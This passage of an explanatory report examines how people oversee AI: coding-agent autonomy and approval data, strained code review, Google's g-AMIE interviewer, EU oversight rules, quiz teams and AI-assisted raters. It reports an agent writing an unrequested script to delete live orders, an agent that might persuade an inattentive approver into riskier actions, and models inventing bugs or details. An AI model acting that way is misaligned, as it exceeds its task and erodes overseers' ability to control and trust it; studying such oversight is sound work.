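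The Turkish students also could not avoid the hints. The researchers' laptops gave access only to the assigned version, and a teacher and another staff member made sure nobody opened other websites. At home, a student who doesn't want to explain what she has tried can switch off the study mode or paste the problem into another chatbot.

Suppose 40% of students switch the mode off and lose 5.4 percentage points in the exam, like the GPT Base group, while the rest lose 0.4 points, like the GPT Tutor group. The average loss is then 2.4 points, nearly half the loss from the plain chatbot. The average could be larger if the students who switch the mode off also copy the most.

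Some signs suggest that many people would take the easier route. In the first pilot of the programming study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot after explicit warnings. They were paid crowd workers with little reason to learn Trio, so students with an exam ahead might behave differently. But *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) found that students in introductory programming also used AI largely to debug their code and get past the immediate problem.

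On the other hand, the hints didn't seem to put the Turkish students off. Bastani and colleagues asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up for the AI's help. Those who had used GPT Tutor offered 3.7 minutes more than students without AI, and those who had used GPT Base offered 2.2 minutes more. But neither group had tried the other version in the trial, so this doesn't show which one students would choose if they had both.

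A trial of a commercial study mode would therefore need to record which students switch it off and still include their exam scores in the results for the group that was offered it. Excluding those students would make the mode look more effective than it would be in a school that adopted it.

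## Coding agents and medical interviewers: the model works and a person supervises

Agents are AI systems with tools for taking action, such as running programs, editing files or sending messages. A student who copies a chatbot's answer still hands in the work herself, but an agent can also hand it in for her. When an agent leads, the person mostly supervises by setting the task, stepping in while the agent is working and judging the result.

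### One task from request to review

Suppose the company that makes the bicycle lamp sells it online, and some customers pay twice because they click "Pay" again when the page is slow. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix this.

The agent reads the company's code and proposes disabling the button after the first click and making the server ignore repeat orders. The engineer approves the plan. The agent then asks what counts as a repeat order, since a customer who orders two lamps within a minute may want both. The engineer replies that only a second attempt at the same payment counts.

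The agent starts to edit files and run tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default, but the engineer switches it to automatic approval. A few minutes later she sees the agent writing a script she never requested, which would delete duplicate orders from the live database, and she interrupts it. At the end, the agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the company's software.

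Different mistakes are easier to catch at each stage. Correcting the plan takes one sentence, but a wrong definition of "repeat order" could take an afternoon to fix once other code depends on it. Permission requests show the engineer one command at a time, and a command can look harmless to someone who has forgotten what came before it. The colleague sees all the finished code but may not know what the engineer and the agent agreed.

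### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step.

| User's role | What the agent does | In the payment example |
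|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and decides | She writes the fix and the agent completes lines of code |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time | She writes the server code and the agent changes the button |
| Consultant | Leads the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | It asks what should count as a repeat order |
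| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential step | It chooses "same customer within a minute" and asks her to confirm |
| Observer | Makes every decision, while the user can only read a log or switch it off | It puts the new code live and she reads about it afterwards |

An operator works in a human-led way, and the last three roles are model-led. With a collaborator, it depends on who takes which part.

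An agent asks a consultant for her preferences but asks an approver only for consent. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI might ask a consultant what she wants from the report. With an approver, it has already settled on a casual document with bullet points, and she can agree without having thought about the report at all. Feng and colleagues list this "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. They also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to allow riskier actions.

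*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. A company would have to classify how people use an agent as well as the agent itself, because one engineer can change roles within ten minutes. She was a consultant when she defined a repeat order and close to an observer with automatic approval on, although she could still interrupt. Her colleague's review at the end has no clear place in the scheme, which mainly describes involvement while the agent works.

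Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level of autonomy by running it on test tasks alone, then with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, until it succeeds often enough. The result would depend on the agent's ability as well as its design, which seems to conflict with their claim that the two are separate. A poor agent that never asks the user for anything might still need a collaborator's help to succeed. The test would then give it a low level of autonomy, although nothing in its design makes it wait for a human.

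### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

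Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but the same figures would also fit a decline in oversight. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and may never need to interrupt. Once she switches to automatic approval, she can stop the same action only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise while the total number of corrections falls. Turns may also last longer under automatic approval, which leaves more time to interrupt.

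Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. They interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). That may be enough if Claude seldom makes mistakes, but Anthropic didn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

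The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns leave a supervisor little to watch. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It can therefore be reasonable for people to intervene less as an agent improves.

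Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that use its models through its public API. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, though that is about 8,000 in the sample. Claude made these classifications, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

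People stop reading permission requests when there are many and few are harmful. According to a later report by Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Suppose the agent asks for permission once a minute, and one request in a thousand would do damage if approved. The user would have to judge 1,200 requests a week to stop about one, and approval would almost certainly become routine. The user may do better to let the agent run and have it stop only for steps such as deleting customers' orders, as long as it recognises those steps.

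### What happens when a request is vague

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reports the most common reasons for all of Claude's stops, including those without a clarifying question:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
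| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason resembles the iterative model-led condition of the product-idea experiment, where people picked one of the model's options. An engineer who chooses between two ways of preventing double payments makes a real decision, but the agent chose the two options. If the best solution is to replace a slow payment provider, she may never consider it.

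Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The usage data can't show whether the questions improved the work, because nobody compared the same task with and without questions.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that asked for missing information with agents that had to guess. The researchers removed important details from descriptions of real software problems and let agents question a simulated user who knew the full description. Agents that asked obtained much of the missing information and solved more problems. However, the models were poor at telling vague requests from complete ones,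 and tended to start work without asking unless their instructions encouraged questions. The simulated user also answered at once and never lost patience, so the experiment measured the benefit of asking better than the delay and annoyance it can cause real users.

Answering a question can take much less time than repairing a wrong guess. If the engineer needs one minute to answer and would need 30 minutes to repair a wrong guess, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a one-in-thirty chance of guessing wrong. LookOut applied the same reasoning to calendar appointments. This reasoning works only if the agent can estimate that chance, which the models in the experiment could not do. Newer models may be better at it.

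### More code than reviewers can read

Coding agents create a different problem for reviewers than for engineers, because every engineer can submit more pull requests for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month.

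They reached the target in the tenth month. The average rose from 21 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. In their most cautious main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to the developers' AI use. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

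| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Careful work increased even though its share fell. If the shares and the 3.1-fold growth are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39), while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

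Careful readings that found nothing wrong are unlikely to explain most of the increase in silent approvals. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests she commented on stayed at about three a month. She seems to have had time to read a fixed number carefully and to have approved the rest without doing so. This is the clearest case in this section of approval becoming routine.

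Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-authored code than with other code. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. The volume of pull requests appears to have reduced the review of all code.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. The researchers acknowledge that such measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The review figures also come from a single company over time, with no similar company without AI for comparison. Conditions there were unusually favourable for using AI, with no limits on spending, so other companies may see less extra code and less strain.

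Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI work. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. The rate for this group was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these contributors got less review than others even then.

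*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI received no explicit review before being closed. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. One would expect the opposite, because these contributors are less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the project.

AI reviewers may catch many of the faults that humans no longer look for, but He and colleagues note that research has only begun to evaluate these reviewers. To check the reviewers' work, humans will need the skills that the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study failed to develop when they handed their coding to an AI assistant.

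### A model that interviews patients

Google's g-AMIE leads the interaction by asking questions, whereas the model that asked questions in the experiments on creative ideas left the main work to the person. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that holds text conversations with patients, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed". Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues designed g-AMIE to interview patients without giving them individual advice, which a physician must approve first (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025).

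When interviewing the man with a blood clot in his lungs, g-AMIE first asks about his symptoms and medical history. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that could distinguish between them, such as whether he has travelled recently. It then summarises what he has said and invites corrections. If he asks whether his condition is serious, it should decline to say. A second AI component checks every reply for individual advice and rewrites the reply up to three times if necessary.

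After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees these beside the full transcript on a screen that Vedadi and colleagues call the "clinician cockpit". She can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She doesn't need to be available during the interview.

The patient answers nearly all the questions, as the founder did when she came up with "Comet". But unlike the founder, whose answers became the name, the patient supplies information that the model uses to write a diagnosis. The model also chooses each question based on its own hypotheses and decides when it has enough information. A model that asks questions therefore leads when it also turns the answers into a result.

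### The g-AMIE trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases with patient actors. Each case had three interviews, one each by g-AMIE, one of 20 physicians with only a few years' experience, and one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants (who often work under a physician's supervision). Both groups of clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rules, withhold advice and write the same kind of note.

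Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. A separate panel of 19 physicians evaluated the interviews, the notes and the reviewers' edits.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
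| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the case designers considered important, 64% compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups. The actors preferred it, and found it more empathetic and better at listening.

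These results don't show that g-AMIE is a better clinician. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and usually tell the patient what they think, so the rules took away part of their normal method. Those in the study also had no training in the new procedure and had to work by text. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the physicians' scores as a measure of real practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors.

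Overseeing a g-AMIE case in the trial took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Cases from g-AMIE took slightly longer to oversee than those from the human groups, probably because its notes were longer.

The overseers' edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Evaluators judged that 43% of the messages to patients had not received appropriate edits. The overseers worked hard. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed, and several described the effort in interviews. A supervisor can thus pay attention and still add little when the model's draft is already better than one she would write.

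Some of the apparent harm may come from how the study measured quality. A very good draft has more room to get worse than to improve, and many edits simply shortened g-AMIE's long notes. The evaluators may also have valued different things from the overseers. The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, but a diagnosis score may not reflect those corrections. The overseers also read the model's diagnosis before forming their own, which put them at the same disadvantage as the radiologists who saw the red triangles immediately.

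An overseer also depends on the interviewer's questions. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. If the patient mentioned the pain, a careful overseer could find it in the transcript. But if g-AMIE never asks the man with the clot about travel, and he doesn't mention his flight, the transcript and the note will both point to pneumonia. The overseer would have to notice the missing question and contact him. Overseers in the trial complained that the system gave them too few ways to do this.

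### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE presented possible diagnoses as topics for patients to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

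A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became distressed or asked to end it. Nobody had to stop one. Supervisors commented in three conversations, including one where AMIE described a patient's past surgery as upcoming. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems.

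Ninety-eight patients attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, the diagnosis in their medical records matched one of AMIE's suggestions in 90% of cases and its first suggestion in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and had received AMIE's suggestions.

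Live supervision can't save physicians' time if each conversation needs its own physician. The study didn't test g-AMIE's procedure of later approval, because every patient was due to see a clinician anyway. Such a procedure depends on clinicians reading the transcript or summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to look at either before the appointment.

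The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show whether the interviews improved care. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial to compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google would run it with the healthcare provider Included Health and recruit patients across the United States, once an ethics board had approved it.

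### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products. The article would probably cover a medical interviewer like g-AMIE if a company sold it in Europe, but it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

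The article mainly places duties on the company that provides the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
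- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

As of October 2026, these duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

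Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve every output. Anthropic opposes such rules, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in less friction, but the software company's experience supports the argument. Requiring a human to approve every pull request would have raised the company's human review rate to 100%, but reviewers could have complied by giving more silent approvals.

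The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. Writers who were warned about a slanted autocomplete shifted their opinions as much as those who weren't, and a clinician who understands automation bias still can't check a transcript she has no time to read. She would probably learn more from her own record. Each month, a clinic could add a few notes with known errors to her queue, remove them before they affected any patient, and tell her how many she had approved. For software companies, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code humans review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which pull requests don't need human review, and tracking the code that humans no longer read.

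## Quiz teams and paid raters: deciding when to believe the model's answer

The physicians who oversaw g-AMIE could rewrite its notes, but people who check a model's answer to a factual question mostly either believe it or reject it. Quiz players with AI teammates make this choice dozens of times in a match.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments with 24 matches. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates from a pool. The 16 agents came from an open competition and used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp" and had to learn during play which ones to trust.

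### Delegating and adopting

The tournaments separated delegation, in which a team lets the AI act without first seeing its answer, from adoption, in which the team sees the AI's answer and decides to use it. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

Teams delegated to the AIs on "tossup" questions, in which a moderator read out clues from hard to easy and the first player to buzz had to answer. A right answer earned ten points, but a wrong one before the end of the question lost the team five and shut all its members out of that question. The AIs could buzz by themselves, so a team could control them only by muting them beforehand. One AI buzzed after a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the AI.

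A team that won a tossup got a three-part bonus question, which followed a human-first workflow. The players agreed on an initial answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. The players chose nitrogen. One AI's answer was carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other's was nitrogen, with 87%. The players kept their answer, which was correct.

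Deciding whether to mute an AI requires comparing its accuracy with the players' own, because an AI that buzzes first takes the question away from them. The players' own buzzes were right 80% of the time, which is worth about 7 points each. An AI that is right half the time earns 2.5 points per buzz on average, so a team may do better by muting it even though its buzzes gain points overall.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have with the AIs always active. Together they got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. These figures are uncertain because nobody knows what the players would have answered if an AI hadn't buzzed first.

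Teams muted the AI too late in 73% of cases, keeping it when it was already losing points, and too early in 18%. The early decisions came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in games of 20 tossups. The paper also reports that the average muting decision came 3.4 questions too early, but this doesn't fit the other figures, because the early decisions could move the average forward by at most 1.8 questions (0.18 × 9.8).

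### Teams did better than either side alone

| Answers to the bonus questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players or at least one AI right at first | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe. In 5.5% of cases, they found a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. An AI's explanation sometimes contained a useful fact even when its answer was wrong. As in Everett's trial, some of the gain may also come from considering the question a second time.

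The conditions favoured teamwork because the question writers looked for questions that would expose different weaknesses in humans and AIs. But the strongest agents scored about 80% on the question set alone, so a team with one of them had little room to improve on its score. Models released since then would probably leave even less room.

### Checking the error rates

Experts missed correct suggestions more often than they were misled by wrong ones. Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities (under-reliance) and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% (over-reliance). These rates correspond to 39 errors in 998 cases and 11 in 666, but the cases add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.

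Both denominators also seem to include cases where the error was impossible. An AI can mislead a team only if the team's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The two AIs agreed in 421 of the 666 cases, and there were only 62 cases in which neither supported the players' right answer. Both AIs must therefore have been right in at least 359 cases (421 − 62), so they could have misled teams in at most 307. Eleven errors in 307 cases is 3.6%.

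The same problem affects the other rate. The table implies that at least one AI was right and the players were wrong in 38.4% of decisions (81.2 − 42.8), or about 553 of the 1,440. If the players missed 39 of those, the rate would be 7%. By this rough recount, both errors were about twice as common as reported. Missed suggestions still outnumber misleading ones, but the players were misled only 11 times, so the gap between the rates is uncertain.

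The over-reliance rate also leaves out teams that started with a wrong answer and then adopted a different wrong answer from an AI. When the players didn't know the answer and had to work out which AI to trust, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, they presumably followed the wrong AI, which is also over-reliance.

### When one AI agrees with a wrong answer

In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players while the other gave the right one. The players kept their wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%). These 20 cases make up about half of the 39 missed suggestions. Confident teams kept their wrong answer in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10.

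Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be part of it, but the players also had a good reason to trust the agreement. The AIs received only the question, so they couldn't copy the players' answer as the model in Everett's trial seems to have copied the doctors'. Agreement was therefore evidence that the answer was right, and it usually was. When exactly one AI supported the players, they were right in at least 183 cases, compared with the 31 in which they were wrong and the other AI was right. If those counts are correct, always keeping the shared answer would have been right at least 85% of the time, and the 64.5% describes only the cases where it would have been wrong.

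A better rule would use the content of the explanations as well as the number of votes. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question. GPT-4o's ratings of whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question were a better guide to whether the answer was right. Of the leading features, only citing specific clues from the question predicted both the players' choice and a correct answer. In one match, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence and the other disagreed with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second AI's answer because they trusted its citation more, and that answer was right.

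Confidence scores helped little. In the roughly 11 decisions where teams used confidence to choose between conflicting answers, they were right about half the time. When teams followed two AIs that agreed, they were right every time, but this is partly because the analysis included only cases where at least one available answer was right. If the players were wrong and both AIs agreed, the case counted only if the AIs were right.

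### Asking a chatbot for help with an answer

The quiz players saw the AIs' answers automatically, but chatbot users have to ask, and many don't know what to ask for. *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering* (Song, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to help them.

Thirty-one people each answered four customer questions about iPhones, such as whether a long app name can run over two lines. They always had a reference document that contained the answer. In one set-up they had no AI, and in the other three they could chat with GPT-4, which also had the question and the document:

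- **Conversation:** an ordinary chat window.
- **Nudging:** a chat window with buttons for asking the model what it could do, to paraphrase the question or to summarise the document.
- **Highlight:** a chat that opened with a few key sentences from the document.

Another 106 people compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. Their choices produced chess-style ratings with an average of 1500.

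| Set-up | All answers | Best seven answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1592 | 1592 |
| Nudging | 1525 | 1645 |
| No AI | 1501 | 1617 |
| Conversation | 1486 | 1639 |
| Highlight | 1467 | 1623 |

GPT-4 alone scored highest across all the answers, but only its lead over Highlight came close to statistical significance. Song and colleagues still conclude that the most successful collaborations beat the AI, because the best seven answers from Nudging and Conversation were rated significantly higher than GPT-4's.

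This comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because it wrote only seven answers. Ratings of individual answers had a standard deviation of about 112 points. If they followed a bell curve, picking the best 7 of 31 answers would raise any group's average by about 145 points. The actual increases were between 116 and 156 points, and after this selection even people without AI scored higher than GPT-4. A fair test would also have picked GPT-4's best seven answers out of 31.

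The buttons helped people in the Nudging set-up get more useful replies than those in the other two chat set-ups. This addressed a problem from a preliminary study, in which 8 of the 12 people had ignored the AI in at least one set-up. But the more useful replies didn't lead to measurably better answers. The raters misjudged their own preferences. Their blind ratings had put the AI first, but when asked, 71 of the 106 said that answers from a human and an AI together were best, and 8 chose AI alone.

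### The average over hundreds of experiments

Song's result is more typical than the quiz teams'. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better one when that was the human, and to do worse than it when that was the AI.

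Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. They used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the process can be rerun as new studies appear. It found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
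|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the update, the average result with AI was better than about 70% of results from people alone. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, so the other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether people with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

The type of task mattered in both analyses. In the update, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone at making decisions, while the two were more evenly matched at creating things. AI also improved people's results most when it was stronger than they were, though a strong AI is hard for people to improve on. Creative work may leave more room for both to contribute, because a writer can combine the best parts of two drafts, while a juror has to choose one verdict.

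Results were also better when humans and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons between studies don't establish causes. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The overall shortfall is probably real, since it appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies, but its size is uncertain. The studies varied enormously, and the AI agents may have misread some of them. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI agent checked more. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because chance tends to inflate the score of whichever side comes out ahead.

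### Critics that find bugs and invent them

AI companies pay people to judge models' answers, then use the judgements to train and test models. A rater who accepts a false answer can teach a model to give more like it. As answers have become longer and harder to check, researchers have started giving raters AI help.

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write critiques of code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than people paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless".

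The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject or change code that worked. Reviewers who used a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones.

A critique is easier to check than a bare verdict. If the critique is that the lamp company's payment code fails when a customer orders nothing, an engineer can test this by running the code with an empty order. She may still overlook a bug that isn't in the critique, because she is focused on the ones that are. Models have become much better at code since 2024, so the study's numbers are mainly of historical interest.

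### A verdict or just the evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied which part of an AI's help a rater should see. They asked paid raters whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same task by searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

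The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

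They then tried nine forms of help, each with a different group of raters, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
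| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped them most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. When the verdict was wrong, they were right only an estimated 45% of the time, assuming their overall accuracy stayed close to that of unaided raters. They over-relied on the AI despite several warnings that the information might be misleading.

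Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Raters with evidence were 73.3% accurate overall, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. The 69.3% doesn't quite match the table, where the two unaided figures average about 67%, so the gain could be from four to six percentage points.

As with evaluative AI, a rater who sees only evidence has no verdict to accept, and she can use a good quotation even if the AI misread it. Suppose she is checking a sentence that says a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI quotes a page that gives 1932 as the end of construction and 1933 as the start of traffic. If the AI concludes that the sentence is accurate, its verdict misleads her, but she could tell from the quotation alone that the bridge opened in 1933.

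Although she judges independently of the AI's verdict, she still relies on the pages it finds. If those pages all repeat a mistake, she is likely to repeat it too unless she searches for herself. Jain and colleagues let raters do their own research online, but judged the AI's accuracy only by its final verdict. They acknowledge that this can't show how raters reacted when the evidence was poor.

### Practice removed the benefit

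Jain and colleagues got their best result by letting a majority vote of raters who saw evidence decide the difficult sentences. This raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unaided raters. But the researchers ran the unaided test first, so many of the raters who later saw evidence had probably already practised the task.

A third round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters averaged 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%, close to the earlier best result. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and giving raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered overall accuracy on the difficult sentences.

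A company that tests a tool on new raters could therefore keep using it long after it has stopped helping them. To check, the company could withhold the tool from some experienced raters every few months and compare them with those who still have it.

### Help that made raters repeat the model's errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items and took the most common answer of three raters on each. They tested two kinds of help:

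- **Three candidates:** Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. It didn't reveal which it thought most likely.
- **Subtasks:** Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

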